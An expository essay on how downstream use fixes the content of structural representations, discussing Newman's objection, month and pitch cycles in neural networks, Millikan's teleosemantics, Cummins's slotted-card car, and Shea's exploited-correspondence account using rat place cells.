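# How downstream use fixes what an internal structural model represents

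## Structure-preserving maps and why one internal structure has many possible targets

A structural representation stands for something partly because the relations among its parts match relations among the parts of that thing. The standard example is a map, where distances between dots match distances between towns, so a traveller can use it to work out how far apart the towns are. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that some brain states represent in this way. Researchers have also found circles of months and spirals of musical notes inside artificial neural networks, which suggests that some states of these networks do too. But a structure that matches one thing usually matches many others equally well, so the match alone cannot settle what the structure represents. Theories of structural representation differ mainly over what to add to it.

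Stating the problem requires three terms. A vehicle is an internal state that carries a content, described without mentioning that content, such as a neuron firing at a certain rate or a list of numbers in a computer's memory. The target is the things and relations that an internal structure represents. The content is what a vehicle represents to be the case, and so what makes it correct or incorrect. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) gives the example of a map on which two points 6.5 cm apart represent that Cardiff is 65 km east of Swansea. The points and the gap between them are the vehicles, and the two cities and the distance between them are the target. The content is that Cardiff is 65 km east of Swansea, so the map would be wrong if the cities were 80 km apart.

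In an artificial neural network, the vehicles are patterns of activity. The network computes in layers of simple units, and each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. The activations of a whole layer at one moment form a list called the activation vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture these vectors, as points in a space. Each unit supplies one axis, so a layer with n units has an n-dimensional state space. With two units, the space is a flat sheet, and the vector (0.3, 0.8) is a point on it. Real state spaces have many more dimensions. MusicGen, a music generator that Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues examined in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026), has 48 layers with 2,048 dimensions each.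 Points in a space stand in relations to one another. For example, one point may lie closer to a second than to a third, and twelve points may form a ring. Relations like these are the usual candidates for the internal side of a match.

### When two structures correspond

Shea's definition of a structural correspondence starts from a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some things in the world. V corresponds to H if and only if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the things and, for every pair of vehicles vi and vj,

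V(vi, vj) holds if and only if H(f(vi), f(vj)) holds.

The function f assigns a thing to each vehicle. It preserves structure if, for every pair of vehicles, V links the two exactly when H links the things assigned to them. For example, place cells are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in one particular spot. Let f take each cell to its spot, let V be the tendency of two cells to activate one another, and let H be closeness in space. The correspondence holds to the extent that cells that activate one another have neighbouring spots and other cells do not. Co-activation is not itself a spatial relation, but it does not need to be, because the definition requires only that the pattern of relations match.

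If f pairs the vehicles with the things one to one, the correspondence is an isomorphism. Shea uses the looser notion of a homomorphism, which lets two vehicles map to the same thing, as when two place cells correspond to the same location. If V holds between two vehicles that map to the same thing, H must hold between that thing and itself. "Less than 5 cm away from" meets this condition because everything is less than 5 cm away from itself, but "is the month after" doesn't, because no month comes after itself.

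Neither notion applies until someone has said which relations f must preserve, so we can't say whether two things "have the same structure" without naming those relations. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, illustrates this with the natural numbers and the fractions. They can be paired one to one, so they are isomorphic as sets. But between any two fractions there is another fraction, while no natural number lies between 2 and 3, so no pairing preserves their order.

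### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman answered the question of what happens if any relation at all may be chosen. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman explained sameness of structure with a group of acquaintances. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. If there are four people and each knows exactly two of the others, the lines join the dots in a ring, and the group has what Newman called a cyclical structure.

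Newman then observed that any collection of things can have any structure, "provided there are the right number of them". This is because logic treats a relation as just a set of ordered pairs, and one can choose whatever pairs produce the required structure. Saying that some relation gives the unperceived world structure W therefore tells us only how many things that world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that the rest follows logically from that number, which leaves nothing further to discover by observation.

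Shea shows how the same argument applies to vehicles. If H is dominance in a group of four macaques, we can take any four internal states and randomly assign one to each monkey. We can then define V as the relation that holds between two states exactly when the monkey assigned to the first outranks the monkey assigned to the second. V exists because four states form sixteen ordered pairs, and V is one of the 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets of those pairs. Whichever assignment we choose, defining V this way makes the states correspond to the dominance hierarchy. By this standard, Shea remarks, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country.

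Ruling out such relations as fakes does not help much. Newman defined a "fictitious" relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. He argued that even if these are excluded, once the things have names, someone can always construct a relation that is not a bare list and still yields the required structure. For example, if four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the first to each of the other three. This relation is genuine, though trivial, so the defender must distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman saw no way to do this for Russell's purposes, because nothing was supposed to be known about the relations except which things they linked.

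With brains and neural networks, unlike Russell's unperceived world, an experimenter can find out which relations among their states affect what happens next, and can discard the others for that reason. Isaac therefore calls it misguided to worry that isomorphism preserves nothing except number, because the worry arises only when the relations have been left open. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, however, separates two readings of the argument. On one, Russell's structural knowledge is only a claim about how many things there are. On the other, it is substantial knowledge of how things are related, but it leaves out which things they are. That omission remains even when everyone agrees on the relation, and a simple example shows its extent.

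### A network with twelve states

Suppose a network has a layer that is always in one of twelve states, s0 to s11. Each state is an activation vector, and the twelve vectors are evenly spaced around a circle in the layer's state space, like the hours on a clock face. The network answers questions such as "which month is six months after August?" An input stage puts the layer into the state for the starting month. An operation then moves it k steps round the circle, from si to the state numbered i + k, subtracting 12 whenever the result passes 11. A decoder turns the final state into a word, mapping s0 to "January", s1 to "February", and so on up to s11, which it maps to "December". August is s7, so moving six steps gives 13, which becomes 1, and the decoder produces "February".

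If we ignore the input stage and the decoder, only the twelve states and the operation remain. Let V be "one step on" and let H be "is the next month after". There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to assign the twelve months to the twelve states one to one, and exactly 12 of them satisfy the definition. Any month can go to s0, but then s1 must take the following month, s2 the one after that, and so on round the cycle. These twelve assignments differ only by a rotation. Each is a relabelling of the others, which means that it reassigns the states to items of the same domain and preserves all the relations in question. The operation cannot distinguish them either, because moving k steps corresponds to "k months later" under all twelve.

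The number of survivors depends on the relation that the assignment has to preserve:

| Relation among the states | Relation among the months | Assignments that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 479,001,600 |
| six steps apart | six months apart | 46,080 |
| one step apart, either way | neighbouring months | 24 |
| one step on | next month | 12 |

Besides the months, the structure also fits the chromatic scale of Western music, which has twelve notes, each a semitone above the last, and returns to C after B. If we assign C to s0, C sharp to s1 and so on, "one step on" corresponds to "a semitone higher". Months and notes are isomorphic targets because we can pair their members in a way that preserves all the relevant relations. The notes also fit in a second way. Going up from C by seven semitones at a time (an interval called a fifth) gives C, G, D, A and so on, reaching all twelve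 notes before returning to C, so "one step on" could equally correspond to "a fifth higher".

### Cycles in trained networks

Networks can develop cycles of months and of notes without being designed to. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the months in order around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traced the circle to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends closely on the interval between them. The paper also proved that if this regularity holds, simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such counts, will arrange the months in a loop.

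Their explanation also shows why the loop doesn't determine which point stands for which month. The intervals between months stay the same if every month moves the same number of places along the loop, or if the order is reversed, since March is as far from May as May is from March. Counts that depended only on these intervals would therefore fit 24 arrangements of the month words equally well, 12 in each direction. Distinguishing among them requires information from other words or from places where the regularity is inexact.

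Yagi and colleagues fed single notes from 92 synthesised instruments into MusicGen and another generator, Jukebox. The resulting vectors lay along a helix that climbs with pitch and turns with the octave. Such a helix is usually pictured from above as a circle of twelve notes, but its shape varied with the sound. In Jukebox, a Hammond organ gave one turn per octave, while a clean electric guitar gave two, which puts C and F sharp in the same direction.

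*From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) came closest to the toy cycle. Lin and Xia trained sparse autoencoders, which split activation vectors into many features with only a few active at a time, on recordings and on copies shifted up by a semitone. They could then link each feature to its counterpart one semitone higher. In two music models, some of these links formed closed rings of twelve features. They found the rings without labels, then needed only one or a few labelled examples to name every member.

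The toy network is still an idealisation, especially in how it operates, because a real network can contain a cycle without calculating by stepping round it. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to do sums with months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the related Llama-3.1-8B also has a circle of months but calculates differently. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten and only then converts 14 into February. It does the addition with neurons that it also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

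### Three questions about one structure

It is easy to run together three different things that a bare correspondence leaves undecided.

In the toy network, we stipulate that "one step on" is the internal relation that counts. In a trained network, the same twelve vectors also differ in length, in their distances from other vectors and in many other ways, and each of these differences gives them a structure. Newman's objection therefore applies here, and Shea answers it by admitting only relations that later processing responds to. The Llama result shows why a relation that is clearly visible on a plot may fail that test.

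Suppose that the states stand for months and that the map must preserve the relation "one step on". There are still twelve ways to assign months to states, and knowing more about the cycle will not reduce that number. Fixing the month for one state determines the rest. If s0 stands for January, the other eleven follow, just as labelling one chord can determine the labels for a whole ring in Lin and Xia's models.

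An anchor cannot determine which of several isomorphic domains is the target, because whoever chooses the anchor has already decided whether it is a month or a note. Lin and Xia faced this problem with one of their rings of features, whose order fits both the twelve keys and the twelve chord roots, since both go up by semitones. In a piece in B flat major, one feature in the ring became active where the chord was built on E flat, the fourth note of that key. They checked which passages of which songs activated the ring's features and concluded that the ring tracks a chord's position relative to the key.

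The last two questions are harder than the toy network's decoder makes them seem, because the decoder produces the names of months but is not part of the cycle. If we replaced it with a decoder that produces the names of notes, and fed in notes at the other end, the twelve states and the operation would stay the same, but right answers would depend on music instead of the calendar. In either case, an experimenter could change the output by copying one state over another. Williams reports broad agreement among defenders of structural representation that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. Use-based theories accordingly give all three questions the same answer: an internal structure represents whatever the processes that use it must be matched to if they are to succeed.

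## Content fixed by the mechanism that uses the representation

The idea that success fixes content goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 described a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. The refusal is useful to the chicken if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and call the belief true if they are. The belief's content is the condition under which the behaviour is useful, so nothing in the chicken's head has to resemble a caterpillar.

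In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned this remark into a theory called success semantics. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives its central principle. A belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is the state of affairs that would be enough for the action to fulfil the desire, whichever desire it is. Suppose you are hungry and a belief of yours leads you to open the fridge. You could eat if there were leftovers inside, but also if a friend were standing there with a spare sandwich, so your hunger alone can't settle what you believe. But the same belief also leads you to open the fridge when you want to use up the leftovers before they spoil, and the sandwich wouldn't fulfil that desire. Further desires rule out more of the alternatives.

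The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes two problems for this principle. First, you act on many beliefs at once, including beliefs about where the fridge is and whether you can walk to it, so no single belief guarantees success. David Papineau, who defends a related theory, applies the principle to whole sets of beliefs, then works out what one belief contributes by comparing the sets that contain it. Second, even a full set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success if gravity fails or the oxygen runs out, and you may have no beliefs about either. Philosophers have proposed solutions, but none is generally accepted.

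The principle also presupposes that desires already have contents. Whyte proposed that the content of a basic desire is whatever makes the desire go away while encouraging the agent to act in the same way next time. Sour milk may end a desire for food, but it does not encourage the agent to drink it again. Imitation cherries are harder to rule out, because someone who wants real ones may not notice the difference and may choose the imitations again. Whyte therefore counted only what would happen in normal conditions. Critics replied that we can't say which conditions are normal without already knowing what the person wants.

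Papineau's solution was to define a desire's content by its history, as the effect for which natural selection or learning has favoured the desire. Once a history of selection supplies the standard of success, the theory no longer needs a creature with desires and can apply to any mechanism with a function.

### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, which is based on functions, is still the main reference point for the family of views known as teleosemantics. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, divides such theories into two parts. In the first, what a representation means is inferred from the reactions of a consumer, a downstream system that responds to the representation as if taking it to mean something. The second part explains this "taking" without assuming an interpreter inside the head, by appealing to the consumer's evolutionary function,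 meaning the results that systematically led to survival and reproduction in the past.

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. According to *Teleosemantics*, the truth condition of each call is the circumstance in which the response to it would help the monkeys survive. The sound of the call does not affect what it represents. If the monkeys had evolved to look up when they heard what is now the snake call, and looking up had saved them from eagles, that call would represent eagles.

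Millikan's procedure starts by identifying a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has shaped to work together, in this case the monkey that calls and the monkeys that listen. The consumer's function is what consumers of its kind have done that explains why they still exist. For the listening monkeys, this is escape. The next step is to find the one explanation that covers most of the past occasions when consumers performed this function. This explanation includes a relation between the signals and the circumstances, such as "there was a leopard about when a monkey gave this call". Millikan calls this relation a mapping rule. A signal's content is the circumstance that the rule pairs with it, which must hold for the consumer to succeed in the historically normal way. "Normal" refers to how past successes came about, not how frequent they were.

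### The honeybee's dance

The honeybee dance illustrates the role of the mapping rule. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in waggling runs, and other workers then fly out to search. The angle of the dance from the vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and other features of the waggling correspond to its distance. The dancer is the producer, and the workers are the consumers, whose function is to reach nectar. Over the history of the species, workers that reacted to dances in this way generally found nectar because it was at the location that corresponded to the dance under the rule. A dance at 84 degrees from the vertical therefore represents nectar 84 degrees from the direction of the sun, even if no ancestor ever danced at exactly that angle, because the rule covers angles in general.

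The example makes it tempting to think that the dances represent directions because rotating the dance matches rotating the direction. Millikan sometimes writes as if such a match were the basic representing relation, with functions needed only to explain error. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that on Millikan's own theory the dependence runs the other way, and illustrates this with a simplified code for distance:

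| Waggles | Distance in an orderly code | Distance in a scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the orderly code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, but the scrambled code has no such formula. Suppose, though, that the workers had evolved to fly 75 metres after one waggle, 300 metres after two, and so on down the last column. They would have found nectar at those distances as long as each dance coincided often enough with nectar at the matching distance. The last column would then give the contents of the dances. Any of the 120 ways to pair five dances with five distances could be the code, given suitable dancers and workers.

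Use therefore settles which of the many matching assignments is correct. In the network with twelve states, the structure left twelve ways of assigning months to states. Like the workers, the decoder picks out one assignment by how it reacts to each state. Shea concludes that the abundance of isomorphisms is no objection to Millikan's theory, because the theory never relied on the mere existence of one.

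A simple mechanism can implement the orderly code, which also extends to dances that no bee has performed before, whereas the scrambled code would not assign a place to a dance with a sixth waggle. Even so, Shea denies that the dance is a structural representation, because no bee compares dances. A worker flies off after following one dance, and its behaviour does not respond to the relation between that dance and another. The workers rely on a correlation between each dance and a place, and the scrambled code would serve them equally well if its correlations were as reliable. By contrast, someone who measures two routes on a map and takes the shorter one relies on relations among the parts of a single representation. Millikan's theory can therefore assign contents to signals whether or not anything uses their structure.

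### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have tested the theory most often on a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal, and the motor system that controls the tongue consumes it. Candidates for the signal's content include "fly here", "food here" and "small, dark, moving thing here". By Millikan's procedure, the content is "food here", because the tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so because the signal coincided with food. The same reasoning rules out the pattern of light on the frog's retina, since light does not feed a frog.

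The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this result depends on how we describe the history. He argued that if all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings had been flies, and vice versa, selection for snapping at flies would equally have been selection for snapping at small, dark, moving things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that causal explanations distinguish between properties even when they always occur together. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark.

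Karen Neander agreed that content depends on function, but started from the function of the system that produces the representation. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On this view, the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The frog therefore makes no mistake when it snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, but it does when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand. Neander argued that this fits the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper. The content Neander assigns to the signal helps to explain how the frog picks out something to snap at, while the content Millikan assigns helps to explain why snapping at such things has kept frogs alive.

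Shea's own view is that the frog's signal represents "something flyish". He accepts that this content is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", because the facts about selection and correlation do not settle whether the category is biological or ecological. "Object worth eating" would be too general, because the frog catches other prey by other mechanisms, and giving all their signals the same content would hide how each one works. Some indeterminacy seems right for a frog, because English words draw finer distinctions than anything in its behaviour or history requires.

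### The kimus and the snorfs

Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the content fixed by use is much further from anything the animal can detect. Creatures called kimus were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that red things produce. The mutants enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun. This keeps them away from predators called snorfs, which hunt in the valleys at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. A kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one if it did.

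Millikan's procedure implies that B represents something like "fewer snorfs this way", and that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski did not find this credible. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorfs, the kimus will eagerly walk towards it, so they seem to want to see red.

But the flag does not decide between the readings. Everyone agrees that red things produce B, so we should expect the kimus to approach the flag on either reading. The readings differ over whether a kimu that approaches it has made a mistake. The kimu is mistaken if B represents a direction free of snorfs, but if B represents red, it is right about the flag and merely unlucky.

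Millikan accepts the strange content and separates what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly represent food, since it cannot see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wanting to see red may be reason enough. Shea gives our intuitions about the case little weight, because we tend to imagine kimus with conscious experiences of colour. If kimus are as simple as the systems Shea's theory is meant for, B represents the direction free of snorfs.

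For animal signals, Withrington takes the opposite course to accounts that derive a signal's content from the benefit it brings. Withrington adds a condition, adapted from Neander, that whatever the signal represents must also be among the causes that make the sender signal. Applied to the kimus, this condition would favour red as the content. It creates a problem in a variation that Shea describes, in which patches of light on the ground trigger the frog's signal and prey lands on them shortly afterwards. The prey has caused nothing when the signal occurs, so the condition would prevent the signal from representing it, yet the frog gets fed only because the prey arrives. If the aim is to explain success, there is good reason to accept distant contents, provided that the signal correlates with the distant condition reliably enough to account for the success.

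### How much of success goes into the content

The worry extends beyond distance. A frog doesn't benefit from snapping at a fly if the fly carries a disease, if a crow is standing nearby, or if there is no air. If content is whatever success requires, the frog's signal might have to represent that the fly is healthy, that no crow is nearby, and that there is air. Alternatively, every signal might have the same, nearly empty content, "acting on this will turn out well", because every signal succeeds when that is true.

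Shea excludes the empty content because it restates that the behaviour succeeded without explaining why. A common reason for excluding conditions such as air and gravity is that they hold whether or not the signal occurs, so they are not specific to it. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, gives a different reason. A bee dance helps the hive only if the weather is moderate, the sun is not eclipsed, and no bee-eater is waiting on the route. But dancers cannot vary their dances with the presence of bee-eaters, and workers cannot use such a variation. Millikan holds that there is no representation where nothing produces and exploits a mapping.

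Millikan makes the same reply about infected flies. The frog's signal could exclude them only if something that reached its eyes carried information about infection, and nothing does. The verdict on the kimus still holds, even though they cannot detect snorfs either, because the red of the sunrise carries information about where snorfs are absent. The red leads kimus uphill, and snorfs hunt below. The producer needs some feature that goes along with the represented condition, but the condition itself need not cause anything.

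Christopher Peacocke raised the opposite problem, that use may give too little content. Some stars are so far away that they can never affect you, so their behaviour can make no difference to whether your actions succeed. A belief you hold about all stars might then concern only the ones that can affect you. Millikan replies that the rule for beliefs about "all" comes from everyday cases in which every item counts, such as the belief that all the cookies have been eaten. She adds that the mechanism that forms beliefs could not adjust them according to which consequences will one day reach the believer. This reply depends on a single rule covering both cookies and stars, and Millikan admits that little is yet known about how people acquire such concepts.

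### How a representation can be wrong

On the view that content is what success requires, an action can still succeed when the representation guiding it is false, as Millikan shows. Suppose a bee's dance points to a spot with no nectar. The workers may still find some on the way, or a strong wind may blow them off course to a patch further west. A trapper waiting at the spot might even carry them to a good site. The dance was still false, because its content comes from the rule that explains most past successes, and today's luck doesn't change that rule. A true dance doesn't guarantee success either, since a worker can fly towards nectar that is there and be caught by a bee-eater on the way.

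Errors may outnumber correct signals. Most sperm never reach an egg, but the function of their tails is still to propel them towards eggs. Likewise, producers need only have been right often enough, under some conditions, for selection to preserve the system. Millikan's theory therefore differs from one based only on how a mechanism behaves now. If a worker bee had a damaged brain and always flew in the wrong direction, its present reactions would suggest a different code, but the dance would keep the content fixed by its history of selection.

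### Cummins's car

Robert Cummins argued that no theory of this kind could account for error. According to Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Cummins's 1996 book set out to explain what cognitive error is and why referring to mental representations helps to explain behaviour. Cummins distinguished a representation's target, which is what a system applies it to, from its content, which is what it fits. This use of "target" is narrower than the usual one, since it covers only what the system is trying to represent on a particular occasion. Someone who tries to find the way around Swansea with a street map of Cardiff applies the map to Swansea, but it fits Cardiff. The error lies in applying the map to Swansea, and nothing is wrong with the map itself.

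For Cummins, error is a mismatch between a representation's content and what a system applies the representation to. Use determines what the representation is applied to. If use also determined the content, the two would always match and error would be impossible. Cummins concluded that content must be intrinsic to the representation and independent of how any system uses it.

His best-known example is a driverless car that steers by a slotted card. As the car moves, cog wheels on its rear axle pull the card through it, and a pin runs along the slot. The car turns right where the slot lies to the right of centre and left where it lies to the left. If the slot matches the bends of a maze, the car gets through without touching the sides. The car does not detect where it is, so it must start from a place that corresponds to the pin's first position. Shea accepts the card as a structural representation,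 unlike the bee's dance, once we add that the car's job is to reach the end of the track. On a single run, the mechanism uses the spatial relations between positions on the card to steer the car.

If the card's slot fits maze A, which first bends left, but the car is in maze B, which first bends right, the car turns left and hits the wall. On Cummins's account, the card still represents the route through A, and the car's mistake is applying it to B. A theory based only on present use would have trouble with this case, because the car fails in B and its present behaviour may not suit any maze.

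But fit alone does not pick out maze A. If the steering were reversed, so that a slot to the right of centre made the car turn left, the same card would guide the car through the mirror image of A. If the cog wheels were changed so that the card moved at half the speed, it would suit a track where each bend lasts twice as long. The same card matches all of these routes under one mapping or another. The machinery that turns the position of the slot into an angle of the wheels singles out one route. Cummins must also appeal to that machinery if the card is to represent one particular maze.

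A use theorist can describe the error without making content intrinsic. The rule that pairs slots with routes comes from the designer's plan, or from how the card and steering worked together on the runs that explain why the car has them. The present run determines only which maze the car is in. Because the rule was in place before the run began, the route it assigns to the card may not match that maze. What the card represents depends on the car's job. If the car has a stock of cards and its job is to get through whatever maze it is in, the card represents the present maze as bending first to the left, which is false. If the designer built the car for maze A alone, the card represents A correctly, and the mistake was made by whoever put the car in B. Cummins's distinction holds in both cases, but use now fixes both sides of it.

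This answer meets the objection that use leaves no room for error, but it implies that a card that fell together by chance, in a car with no designer and no history, would represent nothing, however well it fitted a maze. For Cummins, the fit would be enough for the card to represent the maze. The use theorist can reply that the card would also fit countless other things, and that before anything used it, there would be no reason to pick one of them as what it represents.

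Cummins raised a harder case, which he called forced error, where a system has to represent something that none of its available representations fits. If a maze has corners tighter than any slot can produce, every card is somewhat wrong, but a car with the best card might still bump its way round the corners and reach the end. If content were whatever held on the successful runs, this card would represent the maze as having exactly the corners it has, and so would count as accurate.

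To maintain that the slot is inaccurate, the use theorist has to explain the car's success by an approximate match, which Shea's theory allows. The car gets through because the slot's curve is close to the route, and it would hit the walls less if the curve were closer. This explanation is good wherever a better match would improve performance. Where a better match would make no difference, the two sides still disagree, because Cummins can count the remaining mismatch as an error and the use theorist cannot.

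## Shea's account of exploited structural correspondence

On Millikan's theory, a bee's dance can represent a place even if the code is scrambled, because the workers never compare one dance with another. Shea wanted to identify cases where a system does rely on relations among its vehicles, so that the structure itself helps to fix the content. He first made the proposal in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), where he observes that systems often make no use of even a clear isomorphism between their representations and the world. An isomorphism can therefore help to fix content only if the system uses it. Shea's 2018 book turns this idea into a set of definitions, with the rat's sense of place as the main example.

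### How a rat might plan a route

In recordings of 32 place cells from a rat in a square arena, one cell fires when the rat is in the top right corner, another fires when it is halfway down the left side, and so on. If pulling a lever in the top right corner brings food, the rat can learn to pull it whenever the first cell fires. That habit depends only on the correlation between one cell and one place, so it would work equally well if the cell had no connection with the others. Neighbouring cells in the hippocampus need not stand for neighbouring places, so the cells are not laid out like a printed map.

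The map lies in how the place cells activate one another. Cells for nearby spots tend to activate each other, probably because the rat passes through those spots in quick succession as it explores, and associative learning then links the cells. The links become visible when the rat is resting or asleep and its place cells fire without input about where it is. Some of this "offline" activity follows routes the rat has taken before, and some follows a route it is about to take to a spot where it has found food in the past or has just seen food appear.

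Shea takes this evidence to suggest that rats use the sequences to plan. In his simplified version, the rat runs through several sequences that lead from its current position to the food, picks the one that finishes soonest and follows that route. Since cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together, a shorter sequence usually corresponds to a shorter route. In most models, all the routes are searched at once, with activity starting at the cell for the food's location and spreading outwards through the linked cells. In both versions, the rat uses links between cells as a substitute for distances on the ground.

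This account of planning is still partly a hypothesis, and *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in neuronal activity at any scale. If rats turned out to plan in some other way, Shea would lose his best example, but researchers could still use his definitions to work out what to look for elsewhere.

### What makes a correspondence exploitable

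Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable if it meets one condition on each side. Let V be the relation among a system's vehicles and H the corresponding relation among things in the world. Then:

- processing in the system must be systematically sensitive to V;
- H and the things it relates must be of significance to the system.

Williams illustrates the first condition with a case from the 2014 paper. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and we can pair the neurons in someone's brain with nearby things so that differences in hue match some relation among those things. Even if the match is perfect, it is very unlikely that any process in the brain takes the difference in hue between two neurons as its input, so the hues represent nothing. A place cell's position within its layer of the hippocampus also fails the condition, because only the cell's connections affect what happens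 next. The primary visual cortex may meet the condition, since neighbouring neurons there respond to neighbouring parts of the retina, but neuroscientists debate whether later processing is sensitive to that arrangement.

The vervets' alarm calls fail too, although each call does represent something. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are usually higher than snakes. We can define a relation that orders the calls as eagle, leopard, snake, and it corresponds exactly to "usually found higher up". Height may well matter to a monkey deciding where to look, but a monkey that hears the leopard call responds to that call alone. It does not compare the call with the other two, so the relation among them has no effect on what it does.

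"Systematically" means the same relation should have the same kind of effect wherever it occurs. If processing treats the co-activation of one pair of place cells as a single step along a route, it should treat the co-activation of other pairs the same way. If the relation comes in degrees, as when two neurons fire 1, 2 or 3 milliseconds apart, its effects should vary with the degree according to a common rule.

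The relation must also exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. Shea makes this point against Randy Gallistel, whose 1990 book *The Organization of Learning* bases representation on isomorphisms that an animal's brain uses. Gallistel allows that written numerals can be isomorphic to masses, even though the numerals have no physical order, because an interpretive code can supply one. Shea finds this too liberal. If a process looks up each symbol in a table and produces the reaction listed there, we could call two symbols similar whenever their reactions are similar. But then any collection of symbols would acquire a structure from whatever process read it. The twelve-state network meets the requirement because its states are spaced around a circle and it moves from one to the next as it operates. A network that looked up each answer separately would not meet it just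 because its answers followed the calendar.

A system can gain an exploitable correspondence by learning. To a child who cannot yet count, "one", "two" and "three" are unrelated sounds. Once the child has memorised the sequence, thinking of each word tends to bring the next to mind, and the child can use that link when calculating. Similarly, the rat's place cells respond to places before experience has linked the cells, but the rat has no relation of co-activation to use until those links form.

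What counts as significant in the world depends on what the system does. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade matched India, but nobody could use the match. Shea points out that the British surveyors' achievement was to make marks on paper with spacing that people easily notice and that matched distances important to the colonial government.

### Task functions and unmediated explanation

A correspondence can be exploitable without contributing to what a system achieves. To fix content, it must also help to explain how the system performs its task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning that it can do so in response to a range of inputs and under a range of external conditions. The outcome must also be one that natural selection has favoured, that the system has learned to produce from feedback, that has helped the organism to survive, or that someone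 has designed the system to produce.

The rat can start from many points and take many routes to the place where it found food. It tends to go there because going there earlier brought food. Reaching that place is therefore a task function of this rat, even if none of its ancestors ever saw the arena. The sources of task functions can conflict. A rat gains a new task function when it learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, although pressing the lever does nothing to keep it alive. Shea counts design as a source so that machines can have task functions, but sets it aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

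The explanation may show how the outcome came to be stabilised, for example why earlier journeys ended in food, and how the system produces the outcome from different starting points. A correspondence plays an unmediated role if it contributes to this explanation directly, and a mediated role if it contributes only because the things it matches are themselves matched with other things that account for the success.

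On Shea's account, the rat's map represents space rather than light because distances explain the rat's success more directly. Suppose that brightness varied across the arena and that, while the rat was learning, co-activation happened to match differences in brightness more accurately than it matched distances. Distance would still be the better candidate. The rat found food because it reached the right place, and it got there efficiently because the route was short. Differences in brightness could help explain this only if we added that they correlated with distances.

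When a correspondence meets all these requirements, V holding between two vehicles represents that H holds between the two things they correspond to. If one place cell activates another, this represents that the locations corresponding to the two cells are near each other. Shea offers this only as a sufficient condition, so he leaves open that other things can acquire content in other ways.

Co-activation alone does not determine which location each cell stands for. If the cells' preferred spots form an even grid in the square arena, quarter turns and reflections of the grid preserve every distance, so the pattern of co-activation fits eight different assignments of cells to spots. The correlations between individual cells and places remove this ambiguity. They hold while the rat moves around, and the rat uses them to tell where it is and when it has arrived.

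Once most of the cells are anchored in this way, the rest can get their content from the structure. Shea imagines adding a new place cell that is linked to the others but never responds to the rat's own position. Its links alone would make it represent a location, much as an unlabelled dot on a road map represents a particular place because of its position among the other marks.

The same account can apply to non-spatial relations. Quentin Huys and colleagues trained people on a maze-like task with six boxes, in which pressing a left or right button moved them to another box and won or lost them money. The participants never saw the layout, but they learned to think several moves ahead. They tended to stop considering a path once it began with a big loss. From one box, the best series of three moves gained 50 pence overall, but they overlooked it because the first move lost 70. Shea suggests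 that the brain state for each box may prompt the states for the boxes that can follow it. The order of brain states would then match the order in which boxes can be reached, and people would use this match to plan. He presents this as a possible mechanism, since the neural details are not yet clear.

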